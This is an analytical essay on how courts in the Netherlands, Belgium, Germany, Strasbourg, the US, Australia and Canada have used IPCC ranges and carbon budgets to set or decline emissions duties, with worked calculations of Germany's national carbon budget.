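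The judges chose between two IPCC reports, or at least between two ways of using them, by applying a legal rule about uncertainty. That rule determines who bears the risk that a technology won't become available, which can't be settled with a climate model. The Court of Appeal had applied the same rule to doubts about whether the ordered cut would work. It held that a high degree of plausibility was enough and full scientific certainty was unnecessary.

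### Why the lowest figure

The Dutch courts chose 25 per cent, the bottom of the range, out of respect for the elected branches. Nothing in the science favoured it over 30 or 40 per cent, and the move towards 1.5°C, if anything, favoured a higher figure. The District Court said that any order above 25 per cent would intrude on the government's discretion. The Supreme Court held that dividing the effort among states is in principle a political matter, and that judges may step in only in "clear-cut cases", where a state falls below its "minimum fair share". It called 25 per cent an "absolute minimum" and left the government free to choose how to reach it.

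Eckes and colleagues place the Netherlands among the countries that keep the tasks of courts and parliaments relatively separate. They count Urgenda as a prime example of a court using this strict separation to justify a fully enforceable order. On this view, the judges applied a legal minimum and left every choice above it to the government.

The order required little more than the Netherlands was already expected to achieve. When the Court of Appeal ruled in 2018, official projections put the Dutch cut at 23 per cent by 2020, with a margin from 19 to 27. The government might have reached 25 per cent without any order, though part of the improvement came from a new way of calculating 1990 emissions. Given the danger, the court considered a real chance of falling short unacceptable.

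The Urgenda case also helps to decide between the two readings of "precondition". The Supreme Court said that a state which did nothing would clearly be in breach, and that a state may have to show that its policy keeps it above the lower limit of its fair share. A judge can apply the first rule without a percentage, and can at least demand an explanation under the second. Without the IPCC range, Urgenda might still have won a ruling that the government had failed to justify its policy, but it is hard to see how a court could have ordered a 25 per cent cut. This supports the narrow reading, although the judges did not have to decide a case without such a range, and everyone in this one agreed that the danger was real.

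### Fifty-five per cent in Belgium

In a Belgian case, a court took a similar step but used a different source for the figure. *Climate litigation, separation of powers and federalism à la belge* (Slautsky, 2024) describes the case, Klimaatzaak (Dutch for "climate case"), as the counterpart of Urgenda. In 2021 a Brussels court found the authorities at fault but refused to set targets. According to ClimaTalk's *VZW Klimaatzaak v Kingdom of Belgium*, it reasoned that a court cannot remove a public authority's discretion by determining the content of its obligations. The claimants, left with a favourable ruling but no figure to enforce, appealed.

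On 30 November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal ordered the federal government, Flanders and the Brussels region to cut emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 (Belga News Agency, *Belgium, Flanders and Brussels condemned for inadequate climate policy*). It cleared Wallonia because of that region's results in 2020 and the steps it had taken for the future. According to the claimants' account, published by CleanTechnica (2023), the court found a violation of the European Convention, and the three governments had to agree among themselves who would do what.

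Scientific evidence about the danger can explain why Belgium had a duty to act, but not why the figure was 55 per cent. The IPCC's global figure for 2030 is 43 per cent below 2019 levels, and no simple conversion turns this into 55 per cent below 1990 levels for Belgium. The EU, however, had written that same percentage into law in 2021 as a target for net emissions across all its members. Most likely, the court relied on the science to establish the need for deep cuts and took the percentage from EU policy.

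In Urgenda, the Dutch government relied on the EU's 20 per cent target as its defence, and the courts went beyond it because governments had themselves recognised that science required more. By 2023 the EU target had become ambitious enough for claimants to rely on it instead. A Belgian government can hardly call the figure unreasonable after helping to adopt it in Brussels. But politicians negotiated the figure, so an order based on it shows that Belgium must keep up with its neighbours, not that their joint target is high enough. Such an order also raises again the difficulty of applying a group's target to one member. The Dutch answer, that a rich country has no obvious claim to do less than the average, would probably work for Belgium too.

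When Belga News Agency reported the judgment, it could still be appealed to the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court. The Brussels judges postponed a decision on the claimants' requested penalty of one million euros a month until they had emission figures for 2022 to 2024.

### No agreed percentage for Shell

The method broke down when the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie used it against a company, Shell. In May 2021 the District Court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its global carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent by 2030 from 2019 levels, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The IPCC had given a similar figure in its 2018 special report, which said that worldwide carbon dioxide emissions should fall by about 45 per cent by 2030 from 2010 levels. Walker-Crawford and colleagues find that claimants in cases against companies often ask for cuts that match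 a global pathway or one for the company's industry.

Shell won its appeal on 12 November 2024, as DutchNews.nl's *Shell wins appeal in landmark greenhouse gas climate case* (2024) reported. The Hague Court of Appeal agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, and it used human rights to interpret that duty. Shell was already on course to cut emissions from its own operations sufficiently, but most of the emissions come from customers who burn the oil and gas it sells. The court found no percentage cut for these emissions that scientists agreed on and that could bind a single oil and gas company.

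A global average is a poor guide to what one seller should do. If Shell supplies gas to a factory that used to burn coal, Shell's emissions figure rises, but global emissions may fall. Studies of the oil and gas industry are more relevant, but they gave different percentages, and even an agreed percentage would not establish how much any particular company must cut. The court also doubted that an order would help, since Shell could stop reselling other producers' fuel and leave the trade to competitors. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, had argued that a ruling would not reduce demand for petrol, diesel or gas (Insurance Journal, 2026).

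Urgenda could rely on an IPCC range for a group of countries that included the Netherlands. Governments had adopted that range at one conference after another, and the Netherlands had once chosen a higher figure for itself. In Milieudefensie's case, there was no IPCC range for oil companies, and governments had never divided the effort among companies. Without this support, Milieudefensie lost every claim in the Court of Appeal, even though the danger and the duty were accepted. This is roughly what the narrow reading predicts, except that Milieudefensie did not get even a procedural order. A government might find it harder to defeat such a claim, because human rights law binds states directly and requires them to account for their policies.

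Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that an obligation without a target is too weak to bind anyone. It still wants the 45 per cent target, while Shell says lawmakers should set such limits, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). The Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. It will take no new evidence and will examine only whether the lower court applied the law correctly and explained its findings properly. It could therefore reject the lower court's reasoning without setting a percentage itself. An independent adviser to the court should give an opinion around the end of 2026. Milieudefensie expects judgment in the first half of 2027, while Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts it for the second or third quarter.

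Claims against companies can also fail before anyone discusses a percentage. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, ruling on climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz, did not accept that it had a role in setting companies' climate duties, according to Chambers and Partners.

In April 2026 Milieudefensie began a second case against Shell, this time to make the company stop drilling for new oil and gas fields (*Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, 2026). A judge could grant this without choosing a percentage, but would still have to decide whether new fields are compatible with the temperature goal.

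## From a global carbon budget to a national one

The Urgenda order limited Dutch emissions only in 2020. Two countries that reach the same target for a given year can emit very different amounts on the way, depending on how long they delay the cuts. A carbon budget caps total emissions over the whole period. Claimants turned to budgets after the Paris Agreement, and two leading judgments, one from Germany and one from the European Court of Human Rights, rest partly on them.

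### Why carbon dioxide can be budgeted

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so it accumulates. The warming it causes rises almost in proportion to the total emitted since industrialisation began. In its 2021 report on the physical science, the IPCC estimated about 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) emitted, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The world emits around 40 gigatonnes a year, which adds a little under 0.02°C.

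The line is nearly straight because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne as emissions build up. A tonne therefore warms the planet by about the same amount wherever and whenever it is emitted, whether from a Bavarian boiler in 2021 or an Indian power station in 2035. This lets lawyers add tonnes together or assign them to different countries.

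Once somebody has chosen a temperature limit, scientists can work out how much warming is left, allow for other gases, and convert the remainder into a budget in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Since they don't know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, each budget comes with a probability of staying below the limit. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C gave 420 gigatonnes from 2018 for a 67 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C, and 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of staying below 2°C.

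Methane breaks down in about a decade, so it doesn't accumulate the way carbon dioxide does. The budget therefore covers only carbon dioxide, and scientists have to assume a future path for other emissions. *Germany has used up its "fair share" of CO2 emissions*, an article by Clean Energy Wire, reports criticism of the German budget for covering only carbon dioxide. The council that calculates the budget replies that carbon dioxide accounts for almost 90 per cent of the climate effect of Germany's greenhouse gases.

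A budget also shrinks when scientists revise their estimates. Germanwatch's *1,5°C to stay alive* (2025) gives the IPCC's more recent figure of 500 gigatonnes from 2020 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Walker-Crawford and colleagues cite an estimate of about 130 gigatonnes from the start of 2025, for the same limit and chance. The world emitted roughly 200 gigatonnes in those five years, so revisions must have removed about another 170. A government that had planned around the first figure would have lost about a third of it to revisions alone.

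### The German calculation

A national budget takes one line of arithmetic:

national budget = remaining global budget × national share − national emissions since the base year

The base year is the year from which emissions are counted. The German Advisory Council on the Environment's *Using the CO2 budget to meet the Paris climate targets* (2020) applied this method to Germany and offered the result as a yardstick for national policy. The council, a panel of professors who advise the federal government, chose a warming limit of 1.75°C and a 67 per cent chance of keeping to it. It gave Germany 1.1 per cent of the global budget, equal to the country's share of world population in 2016. It calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards.

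Rounded figures reproduce the result:

1. A limit of 1.75°C lies halfway between 1.5°C and 2°C, so the IPCC's two budgets imply about 800 gigatonnes from 2018.
2. The council counted from 2016, the year the Paris Agreement took effect. Adding the world's emissions for 2016 and 2017 gives about 880 gigatonnes.
3. Germany's 1.1 per cent of that is 9.7 gigatonnes.
4. Germany emitted about 3 gigatonnes from 2016 to 2019, which leaves 6.7.

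The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and set yearly emission amounts for each sector. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) adds these amounts up to roughly 7 gigatonnes. About 88 per cent of Germany's emissions are carbon dioxide, so the Act allowed a little over 6 gigatonnes of it by 2030. Less than 1 gigatonne of the council's budget would then remain, barely enough for another year at the emissions expected in 2031. This figure overstates what would remain, because the yearly amounts left out forestry and other land use as well as international flights and shipping.

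The answer changes a great deal with the rule for sharing. The Constitutional Court's order also puts Germany's share of current world emissions at almost 2 per cent and its share of all past emissions at 4.6 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with these figures, always for a 67 per cent chance. The results are approximate, in gigatonnes from 2020:

| Rule for dividing the budget | 1.5°C | 1.75°C | 2°C |
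|---|---|---|---|
| By population (1.1%) | 2.5 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| By current emissions (2%) | 7.1 | 14.6 | 22.1 |
| Equally per person, counting all emissions since 1850 | −74 | −70 | −66 |

If each country keeps its present share of emissions, the 2019 Act appears to keep Germany well within its budget for 1.75°C. Germany would emit about 6 gigatonnes by 2030 and roughly 5 more if emissions then fell in a straight line to zero in 2050, which would leave over 3 gigatonnes unused. If countries divide the budget by population, Germany has almost nothing left after 2030. The last row counts past emissions as part of the total to be shared. The world had emitted about 2,200 gigatonnes by the end of 2015, and Germany had emitted 4.6 per cent of that, or about 100 gigatonnes. Its equal per-person share of past emissions and the remaining budget combined would have been about 34 gigatonnes.

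The people who sued Germany made an argument of this last kind. Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that the plaintiffs objected to dividing the global budget by population and cited a study according to which Germany had already used up its fair share.

### Five choices that science leaves open

Nobody can calculate a national budget without settling five matters that climate science doesn't decide:

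- The first is the temperature limit. Moving from 1.75°C to 1.5°C cuts Germany's population-based budget by more than half.
- Somebody must also choose the probability of staying below the limit, which the Paris Agreement doesn't give. In the 2024 update by the German Advisory Council on the Environment, the European Union's budget for 1.5°C is 4.9 gigatonnes for a 67 per cent chance and 8.7 for an even chance.
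- The fairness rule can move the answer from a comfortable surplus to a large debt. International law offers principles, such as each country's responsibility and capabilities, but no formula.
- A later base year favours countries that emit more than their share. If the council had counted from 2020, Germany would have had about 7.8 gigatonnes instead of 6.7. Counting from 1990, when governments were beginning to negotiate about the climate, would have put it several gigatonnes in debt.
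- Each tonne that a country expects to remove from the air later allows it to emit another tonne now. The IPCC considers some removal essential for 1.5°C, but nobody knows how much will be possible on a large scale.

Governments made the first choice when they signed the Paris Agreement, though they agreed on a range rather than a single figure. An expert panel made most of the other choices for Germany. The panel's choices were reasonable and it explained them, but a judge who enforced the 6.7-gigatonne budget would also have been enforcing those choices.

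### What the Constitutional Court did with the figure

The German case, usually called Neubauer after one of the complainants, combined four complaints. The complainants included children and young adults in Germany and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. They relied on their rights to life, health and property, and some also relied on a budget of 3.465 gigatonnes, even smaller than the council's.

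Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations, but it doesn't specify a limit on warming or emissions. The Federal Constitutional Court took its limit from the Climate Change Act, in which parliament had adopted the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The judges said parliament could change that goal, but only openly. It couldn't pass yearly emission amounts that were inconsistent with the goal and then claim to have revised it.

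The court needed a carbon budget to compare Germany's emissions with a temperature limit. It called the council's calculation of 6.7 gigatonnes methodologically sound but would not use the result as "an exact numerical benchmark". The IPCC had said that uncertainty about how the climate responds could change the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1 per cent of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two thirds of the council's figure. There were also doubts about how to divide the global budget among countries. The emissions allowed under the Act would use up nearly all of the 6.7 gigatonnes by 2030, and the court found no violation of Article 20a.

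The judges also refused to let the government ignore the figure. The federal government had argued that the IPCC's estimates were too uncertain to support any conclusions. The court answered that the real budget might as easily be smaller as larger. Where damage may be irreversible, the legislature must consider even indications of it, provided they are reliable enough. Germany also could not justify ignoring the figure by saying that its share was impossible to determine.

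The complainants won on a different ground. Almost everything people do still emits some carbon dioxide, from heating a flat to building a house. If Germany used up most of its budget by 2030, people who were young in 2021 would later face drastic restrictions. The court held that parliament must spread the burden over time and had not done enough about the years after 2030. The Act merely required the government to set the emission amounts for those years by ordinance in 2025. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate that period properly, but did not order a specific percentage cut.

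The budget was therefore evidence of a risk. Its exact size mattered little, because the years after 2030 would be hard with either 4 gigatonnes or 8, though a budget of 30 gigatonnes would have made the argument about lost freedom much weaker. The case fits the narrow reading of "precondition" well, since the court found a breach even though it distrusted the figure, and it did not order a specific level of cuts. But the court's doubts were about the size of the budget, and nobody in the case doubted that carbon dioxide warms the planet or that the total has to stop growing.

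Within months, parliament raised the cut for 2030 to 65 per cent and moved the date for greenhouse gas neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The German Advisory Council on the Environment also revised its budgets. EEAC's *A justified ceiling to Germany's CO2 emissions* (2022), a notice from a network of European advisory councils, reports that Germany's budget for 1.5°C would run out in 2031 and the one for 1.75°C in 2040. In its 2024 update, the council said that Germany had used up the 1.5°C budget and had 3.8 gigatonnes left for 1.75°C, which would last until 2036 if emissions fell in a straight line. New complaints have since challenged the Act as amended in 2024, and in October 2025 the council (2025) sent the court a statement with a budget updated to the start of that year.

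### Should courts use 350 parts per million instead?

Some American climate lawyers think courts should not accept the Paris limit. Our Children's Trust, the law firm behind Juliana v. United States, argues that 1.5°C is the product of a negotiation, and that a judge protecting fundamental rights should ask what would keep the climate stable. The firm says this requires a carbon dioxide concentration of no more than 350 parts per million.

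The figure of 350 parts per million comes from a 2008 paper by the climate scientist James Hansen and several colleagues, who asked what concentration would preserve a planet like the one on which civilisation developed. It counts only carbon dioxide, whereas the 450 parts per million in Urgenda included other greenhouse gases. The concentration of carbon dioxide passed 350 in the late 1980s and is now above 420. By this measure no country has any budget left, and the world would have to end its emissions and also remove more than 500 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

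The lawyers are right that the 1.5°C target is partly political. The Federal Constitutional Court called the acceptable level of warming a question of climate policy, which the natural sciences can't answer. But the 350 ppm target is partly political too. Hansen and his colleagues started from the goal of keeping the climate in which people built their farms and cities. Many people would share that goal, and scientists can work out what it requires, but somebody still has to choose it over a cheaper and more dangerous one.

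Governments have repeatedly adopted the 1.5°C limit, which is why the International Court of Justice could treat it as their agreed goal in 2025. A court that uses it can hold a government to a limit the government has accepted. No treaty contains the 350 parts per million figure, so a judge who used it would have to impose her own limit.

The weakness of this reply is that governments could agree on a limit that is far too high. The complainants in Neubauer made a milder version of this argument. They wanted 1.5°C as a strict maximum and relied on the IPCC's finding that 2°C is considerably riskier. The German judges said the finding gave cause for concern, but the remaining uncertainty left parliament room to decide how much risk to accept. They added that new and sufficiently reliable findings could oblige parliament to set a different target, and that the court could review whether parliament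 had done so. A claimant with strong evidence against the Paris limit could therefore challenge it, but she would have to prove that no responsible legislature could keep it, which is much harder than proving that a lower limit would be safer.

### Strasbourg and the missing Swiss budget

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the case brought by the association of older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights did something the German judges had not. It treated the lack of a national budget as a defect in itself. Paragraph 550 of the judgment sets out five things it will look for. A state should:

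1. set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify its remaining carbon budget until then, or use an equivalent method of quantifying future emissions, in line with national or global climate commitments;
2. set interim targets and pathways that could in principle meet the overall goal in time;
3. provide evidence that it has met its targets or is on the way to meeting them;
4. keep the targets up to date with due diligence, using the best available evidence;
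5. act in good time, and appropriately and consistently, when it makes and carries out its laws.

The Court weighs the five criteria together, so failing one doesn't automatically breach the Convention. A summary by the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue, *ECtHR Senior Women for Climate Justice v. Switzerland* (2024), mentions the carbon budget in the first criterion but leaves out the equivalent method, which later mattered a great deal.

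Switzerland had missed its 2020 emissions target. Voters had rejected a new climate law in 2021, and the country had no adequate rules for the years after 2024. It had also never calculated a national carbon budget. Its government told the European Court of Human Rights that there was no established method for doing so, and that its climate policy was similar in approach to setting such a budget.

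The Court doubted that a state could regulate emissions effectively without quantifying a national limit in some way. It cited the German judges, who had rejected the claim that a country's share is impossible to determine. It also thought that a country's own climate plan under the Paris Agreement could hardly make up for a missing budget. This partly meets Chief Justice Roberts's complaint in *Rucho* about standards that the defendant supplies, because the state has to show how its promise relates to a limit on total emissions.

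The judgment includes an estimate that Switzerland's remaining carbon budget from 2020 was 0.44 gigatonnes, based on an equal share per person and a 67 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C. Under Swiss plans, that would last until about 2034. The Court observed that Switzerland was allowing itself more than even an equal per-person share, but it did not order the country to keep to 0.44 gigatonnes or any other amount. EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space take 2* describes the Court's approach to the remedy as declaratory, meaning that the Court stated the violation and left the repair to others.

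#### How much the duty requires

Lawyers disagree about whether a state's carbon budget has to be fair or whether any budget will do. *Rule 9.2 Communication from NGOs* (2025), a submission to the Committee of Ministers, argues that only a scientifically grounded fair share of the effort needed for 1.5°C can satisfy the judgment. It relies on the Court's statement that states must act "on the basis of equity and in accordance with their own respective capabilities". On a less demanding reading, the duty is procedural. A state must quantify its future emissions and explain how it did so, and the Court checks only whether it has done this, not whether the amount is fair.

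The wording gives some support to both. "Equity" would be an odd word to use if any figure would do. But the first criterion allows an equivalent method, and it refers to national "and/or" global commitments, so a state can argue that a path to its own net-zero date is enough. The judges do not say which fairness rule to use, and it is hard to see how the Court could enforce fairness without eventually choosing one, or at least ruling some out.

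The calculation above includes only emissions from a country's own territory. Bähr, the women's lead lawyer, reads the judgment as requiring Switzerland to also take account of emissions from making the goods it imports (Bähr 2025). On this reading, a country that buys much of its steel, clothing and electronics abroad would use up its budget faster.

In *The Trouble with Carbon Budgets, Offsets and Removals in Climate Litigation*, Bluwstein (2026) argues that this makes the judgment impossible to carry out meaningfully. Switzerland's fair-share budget is already negative, he writes, and its per-person budget is almost gone. Keeping to the fair-share budget would require an emergency stop that no state could withstand. The Court avoided the obvious alternatives of paying for cuts abroad or counting on removing carbon dioxide later. His argument is strongest against having a court enforce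 a fair-share budget literally. It is weaker against the procedural reading, because even a country with a negative budget can publish the figure and explain how it plans to deal with the debt.

#### How the Committee of Ministers judged Switzerland

The Committee of Ministers supervises the Swiss response without prescribing specific measures, as International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* notes. KlimaSeniorinnen's *Communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2025), submitted to the Committee in January, objected that Switzerland was still citing the lack of an agreed method to justify having no carbon budget.

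The Committee first examined the case in March 2025. According to Swissinfo, it regarded several points as resolved, including the revised carbon dioxide law, which took effect that January with targets up to 2030. It noted "with interest" that Switzerland had evaluated an initial carbon budget, and asked for more information about the method. Raphaël Mahaim, one of the association's lawyers, told Swissinfo that the Committee was demanding a carbon budget and called the decision a "stinging rebuke".

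He was too optimistic. At its second examination, on 17 September 2025, the Committee stopped insisting on a budget tied to 1.5°C, according to a press release by KlimaSeniorinnen (2025). Instead, it invited Switzerland to set up a national body to monitor progress. Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that the Committee accepted how Switzerland had quantified its future emissions as consistent with the judgment, although it remains unclear whether the Swiss targets reflect a carbon budget. They cite other scholars who call this a "minimalistic" understanding of the duty, and attribute it partly to the Committee's limited competence in climate policy. The Committee's members also represent governments that owe the same duty, and few of them would welcome a strict precedent.

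The association disputed the outcome in another submission to the Committee in January 2026, KlimaSeniorinnen's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026). The case seems to have remained open that summer, since the Grantham Research Institute's *Submission to the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe* (2026) appeared on 26 August. For now, a state can probably satisfy the Committee by setting a dated path to net zero and adding up the emissions along it. The path has to be explicit, which is more than Switzerland had in 2024, but the state largely chooses how fast its emissions fall.

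### Bonaire

National courts can read the Strasbourg criteria more strictly than the Committee does. A comment on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog based in Germany, points out that paragraph 550 addresses the judiciary as well as governments and parliaments, so national judges can apply it too. A Dutch court did so on 28 January 2026.

Bonaire is a small Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. Greenpeace Netherlands sued the state, arguing that it did too little to protect the islanders because it was cutting emissions too slowly and had failed to prepare the island for warming. According to Dialogue Earth, Greenpeace wanted a Dutch target of net zero by 2040, ten years earlier than the official one, as the country's fair share of the effort to limit warming to 1.5°C. The state replied that it treated Bonaire differently from the European part of the country because their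 climate and geography differ.

The District Court in The Hague agreed with most of Greenpeace's claims, according to ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers. It found that the state had failed to protect the islanders' private and family life, and had discriminated against them by not taking adequate and timely steps to adapt Bonaire to climate change. Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026) calls this the first recorded Dutch case to apply the KlimaSeniorinnen framework. The judges used the UN climate treaty and the Paris Agreement, among other sources, as the substantive standard for deciding whether the state had met its duties.

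The two main parts of the order require the state to write absolute emission targets for the whole economy into law, with interim targets up to 2050, and to draw up and carry out by 2030 an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire. Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) stresses that the court prescribed no specific figures. The targets must still make a fair contribution to keeping warming to 1.5°C, and the state has 18 months to set them, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Hague District Court orders the State of the Netherlands to adopt*.

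When the same court ordered a specific cut in Urgenda, it could rely on an IPCC range for developed countries. No such range for 2030 or 2040 has comparable government backing. Politics may also have influenced the Bonaire ruling. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) describes a court aware of the contested political context, which combined potentially far-reaching statements about Dutch duties with a procedural remedy meant to encourage dialogue.

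The Bonaire order goes further than the Committee of Ministers did with Switzerland, because it requires the new targets to be fair. But it postpones the hardest dispute, which is how to measure fairness. If Greenpeace goes back to court over those targets, a judge will have to decide whether to judge them by a division of the carbon budget based on population, wealth or past emissions, or whether they fail all three tests. The state announced on 10 April 2026 that it would appeal, so a higher court may overturn the order before then.

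## Climate rulings decided by something other than the numbers

Agreed science is not enough to win a climate case. Claimants in the United States, Australia and Canada have lost even though the judges accepted their science. Whether a claimant needs agreed science to win is harder to test, because people can agree that warming is dangerous and still disagree about how much one country must cut. The claimants in Urgenda won with agreed science, but that doesn't show that claimants without it would lose. Courts in Ireland, France and South Korea have ruled against their governments without working out from the science how much was enough.

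### An American court that found no order it could make

In 2015, twenty-one young people, an environmental organisation and a "representative of future generations" sued the US federal government. They claimed a constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life" and sought an order requiring the government to plan how to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air. In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the case two to one.

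In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. Judge Andrew Hurwitz wrote for the majority that the government had understood the danger of fossil fuel emissions for decades. The Johnson administration warned about them in 1965, and in 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency called it extremely risky to wait and see. Because no trial had taken place, the judges had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the claimants, but the government contested so little of it that a trial would probably have established the same facts.

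To sue in a US federal court, a person needs standing, which means that she has suffered a concrete injury, the defendant helped cause it, and a court order is likely to help. Hurwitz found enough evidence of injury and cause. One claimant said that water scarcity had forced her to leave her home, and another had repeatedly evacuated a coastal house because of floods. The claim failed because he held that no federal judge had the power to make the order they wanted. He also doubted that the order would do much for their injuries. *Redressability of Climate Change Injuries After Juliana* (Lifson, Bustos and Brunstein, 2020) points out that only the holding about judicial power decided the case. They think the doubts about effectiveness conflict with Massachusetts v. EPA, a 2007 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that slowing the growth of emissions was enough.

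Hurwitz was prepared to assume that the claimants' experts were right about the limit of 350 parts per million, but he could not see how to turn it into an order. Those experts thought that ending federal subsidies and leases would not be enough, and that the country needed to fundamentally transform its energy system. Somebody would have to decide how much to spend on public transport and how fast to switch to renewable energy. The claimants answered that the court could order a plan and leave those decisions to the government. Hurwitz replied that a judge would later have to rule on whether the plan was good enough and supervise it for decades. He cited *Rucho*, the gerrymandering case, and thought it impossible to reach a different conclusion about the climate.

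The Dutch Supreme Court, which had upheld the Urgenda order four weeks earlier, could start from a range of emissions cuts for developed countries, whereas 350 parts per million is a concentration for the whole atmosphere and doesn't specify what any one country must do. The American claimants might still have lost with a national percentage, since most of Hurwitz's objections would apply to that too. Those objections are open to question even in American law. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also titled *Juliana v. United States*, criticises the suggestion that a court always needs "limited and precise" standards before it can order a remedy. Hurwitz himself cited *Brown v. Plata*, a 2011 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld an order to reduce the population of California's overcrowded prisons to 137.5 per cent of design capacity. Judges had settled on that figure after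 hearing experts.

*Juliana* also limits where the narrow reading of "precondition" applies. On that reading, a missing figure restricts only what a court can order. But in a US federal court, a claimant who can't get a useful order has no case. Hurwitz said that declaring the government in violation of the Constitution might comfort the claimants but would not reduce their injuries. The European Court of Human Rights thought a declaration worth giving, and its ruling against Switzerland was little more than that. The narrow reading therefore works only in legal systems where judges may find a breach and leave the remedy to others.

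The law firm behind *Juliana* later used similar science to win *Held v. Montana* in state court. In December 2024, the Montana Supreme Court struck down a law that barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. Montana's constitution, unlike the US Constitution, explicitly guarantees a "clean and healthful environment".

### Australia's targets and the missing duty of care

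Boigu and Saibai are low islands in the Torres Strait, near Papua New Guinea. Two elders, Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai, sued the Australian government for negligence on behalf of the islanders. They argued that the government had set its emission targets without proper regard to the best available science on keeping warming to 1.5°C, and that the islanders were losing sacred sites, burial grounds and their traditional way of life as a result.

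Justice Michael Wigney accepted most of the islanders' facts. In the summary he issued with the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), he wrote that the government had paid "scant if any regard" to the best available science when it set emissions targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021. Those targets were inconsistent with what the science indicated Australia needed to do. He was less critical of the higher target that a new government set in 2022, which took some account of the science. He also found that if the government had owed the islanders the duty they described, it would have breached that duty by setting its 2030 target and again by reaffirming it.

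But Wigney held that the government owed no such duty. Under Australian appeal rulings that bound him, the law of negligence does not cover decisions of "high or core government policy", because a court has "no proper criterion" for judging whether they are reasonable. Although he found that the targets fell short of the science, he explained that a responsible government may also weigh economic, social and political considerations when it sets a target. Climate scientists who can say whether a target fits a 1.5°C limit still can't say how much weight a government should give to jobs in coal mining.

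The islanders also lost a second claim, which needed no global target. They said the government had been late and unreliable in paying for seawalls on six islands, and the money had run out before all the walls were finished. A judge can easily check whether a wall exists, so the lack of a scientific measure can't explain why this claim failed. Wigney rejected it partly because allocating public money is core policy. He also found that the government had eventually paid everything the local council asked for.

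Australian negligence law was a further obstacle, because it does not compensate people for the loss of customs and traditions. Wigney also found no proof that the weak targets had materially contributed to the harm, since the extra emissions would have raised the global temperature by an almost immeasurable amount. One of the climate scientists who testified compared this argument to that of a taxpayer who stops paying because the government would never notice the missing money. Wigney quoted the comparison with apparent sympathy and stressed that he was not excusing the targets.

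The first Urgenda judgment also relied on an ordinary civil duty of care, and the Dutch claimants won, so negligence law's origins in cases about careless drivers and doctors are not enough to explain the result. The two courts had similar scientific evidence but disagreed about whether such a duty can apply to national policy.

The islanders have appealed. According to the National Indigenous Times' *Elders continue legal battle to protect island homes*, their lawyers argue that the government owes the islanders a duty, that its additional emissions are a legal cause of harm, and that the law should compensate cultural loss. AAP's *Appeal puts climate duty of care back in the spotlight* reports that a four-day hearing began in Melbourne on 28 July 2026. The appeal judges are freer than Wigney was to develop the law of negligence.

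### Ontario's target and the repeal of the law behind it

In 2018 a new government in the Canadian province of Ontario repealed the law behind its emissions trading system, which had set a target of cutting emissions to 37 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. Ontario replaced this with a target of 30 per cent below 2005 levels, which the claimants' experts said would allow another 200 million tonnes of emissions. Seven young people argued that the new target violated the rights to life and security of the person (section 7) and to equality (section 15) in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

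Justice Marie-Andrée Vermette (2023), in *Mathur v. His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario*, agreed with the claimants about the science and much else. She found that Ontario's target "falls severely short of the scientific consensus", which ABlawg (2024), the University of Calgary's law blog, counts among several important findings in the claimants' favour. She called the gap between the target and the cuts needed worldwide "large, unexplained and without any apparent scientific basis". Ontario argued that it produces less than one per cent of global emissions. Vermette answered that its contribution was "real, measurable and not speculative", as Castanet's *Judge dismisses youth climate lawsuit over Ontario's greenhouse gas targets* reports. Wigney later gave much more weight to a similar argument, but he had to decide whether weak targets had caused a particular loss to particular people.

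Vermette also refused to calculate Ontario's fair share of the carbon budget. According to Mondaq's *First Justiciable Climate Claim In Ontario*, a law firm's note on the ruling, she thought a court had no legal basis for choosing among the many factors involved. But she did not think the case failed for that reason, because she could see that the target was far too low without knowing exactly where it should have been. Justice Kagan had made a similar argument about extreme maps in *Rucho*.

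The claimants lost because Vermette thought they were asking for a positive right, meaning a right to have the government act rather than a right to be left alone. Canadian courts have been reluctant to read such rights into the Charter, and she held that she could find no violation under the law as it stood.

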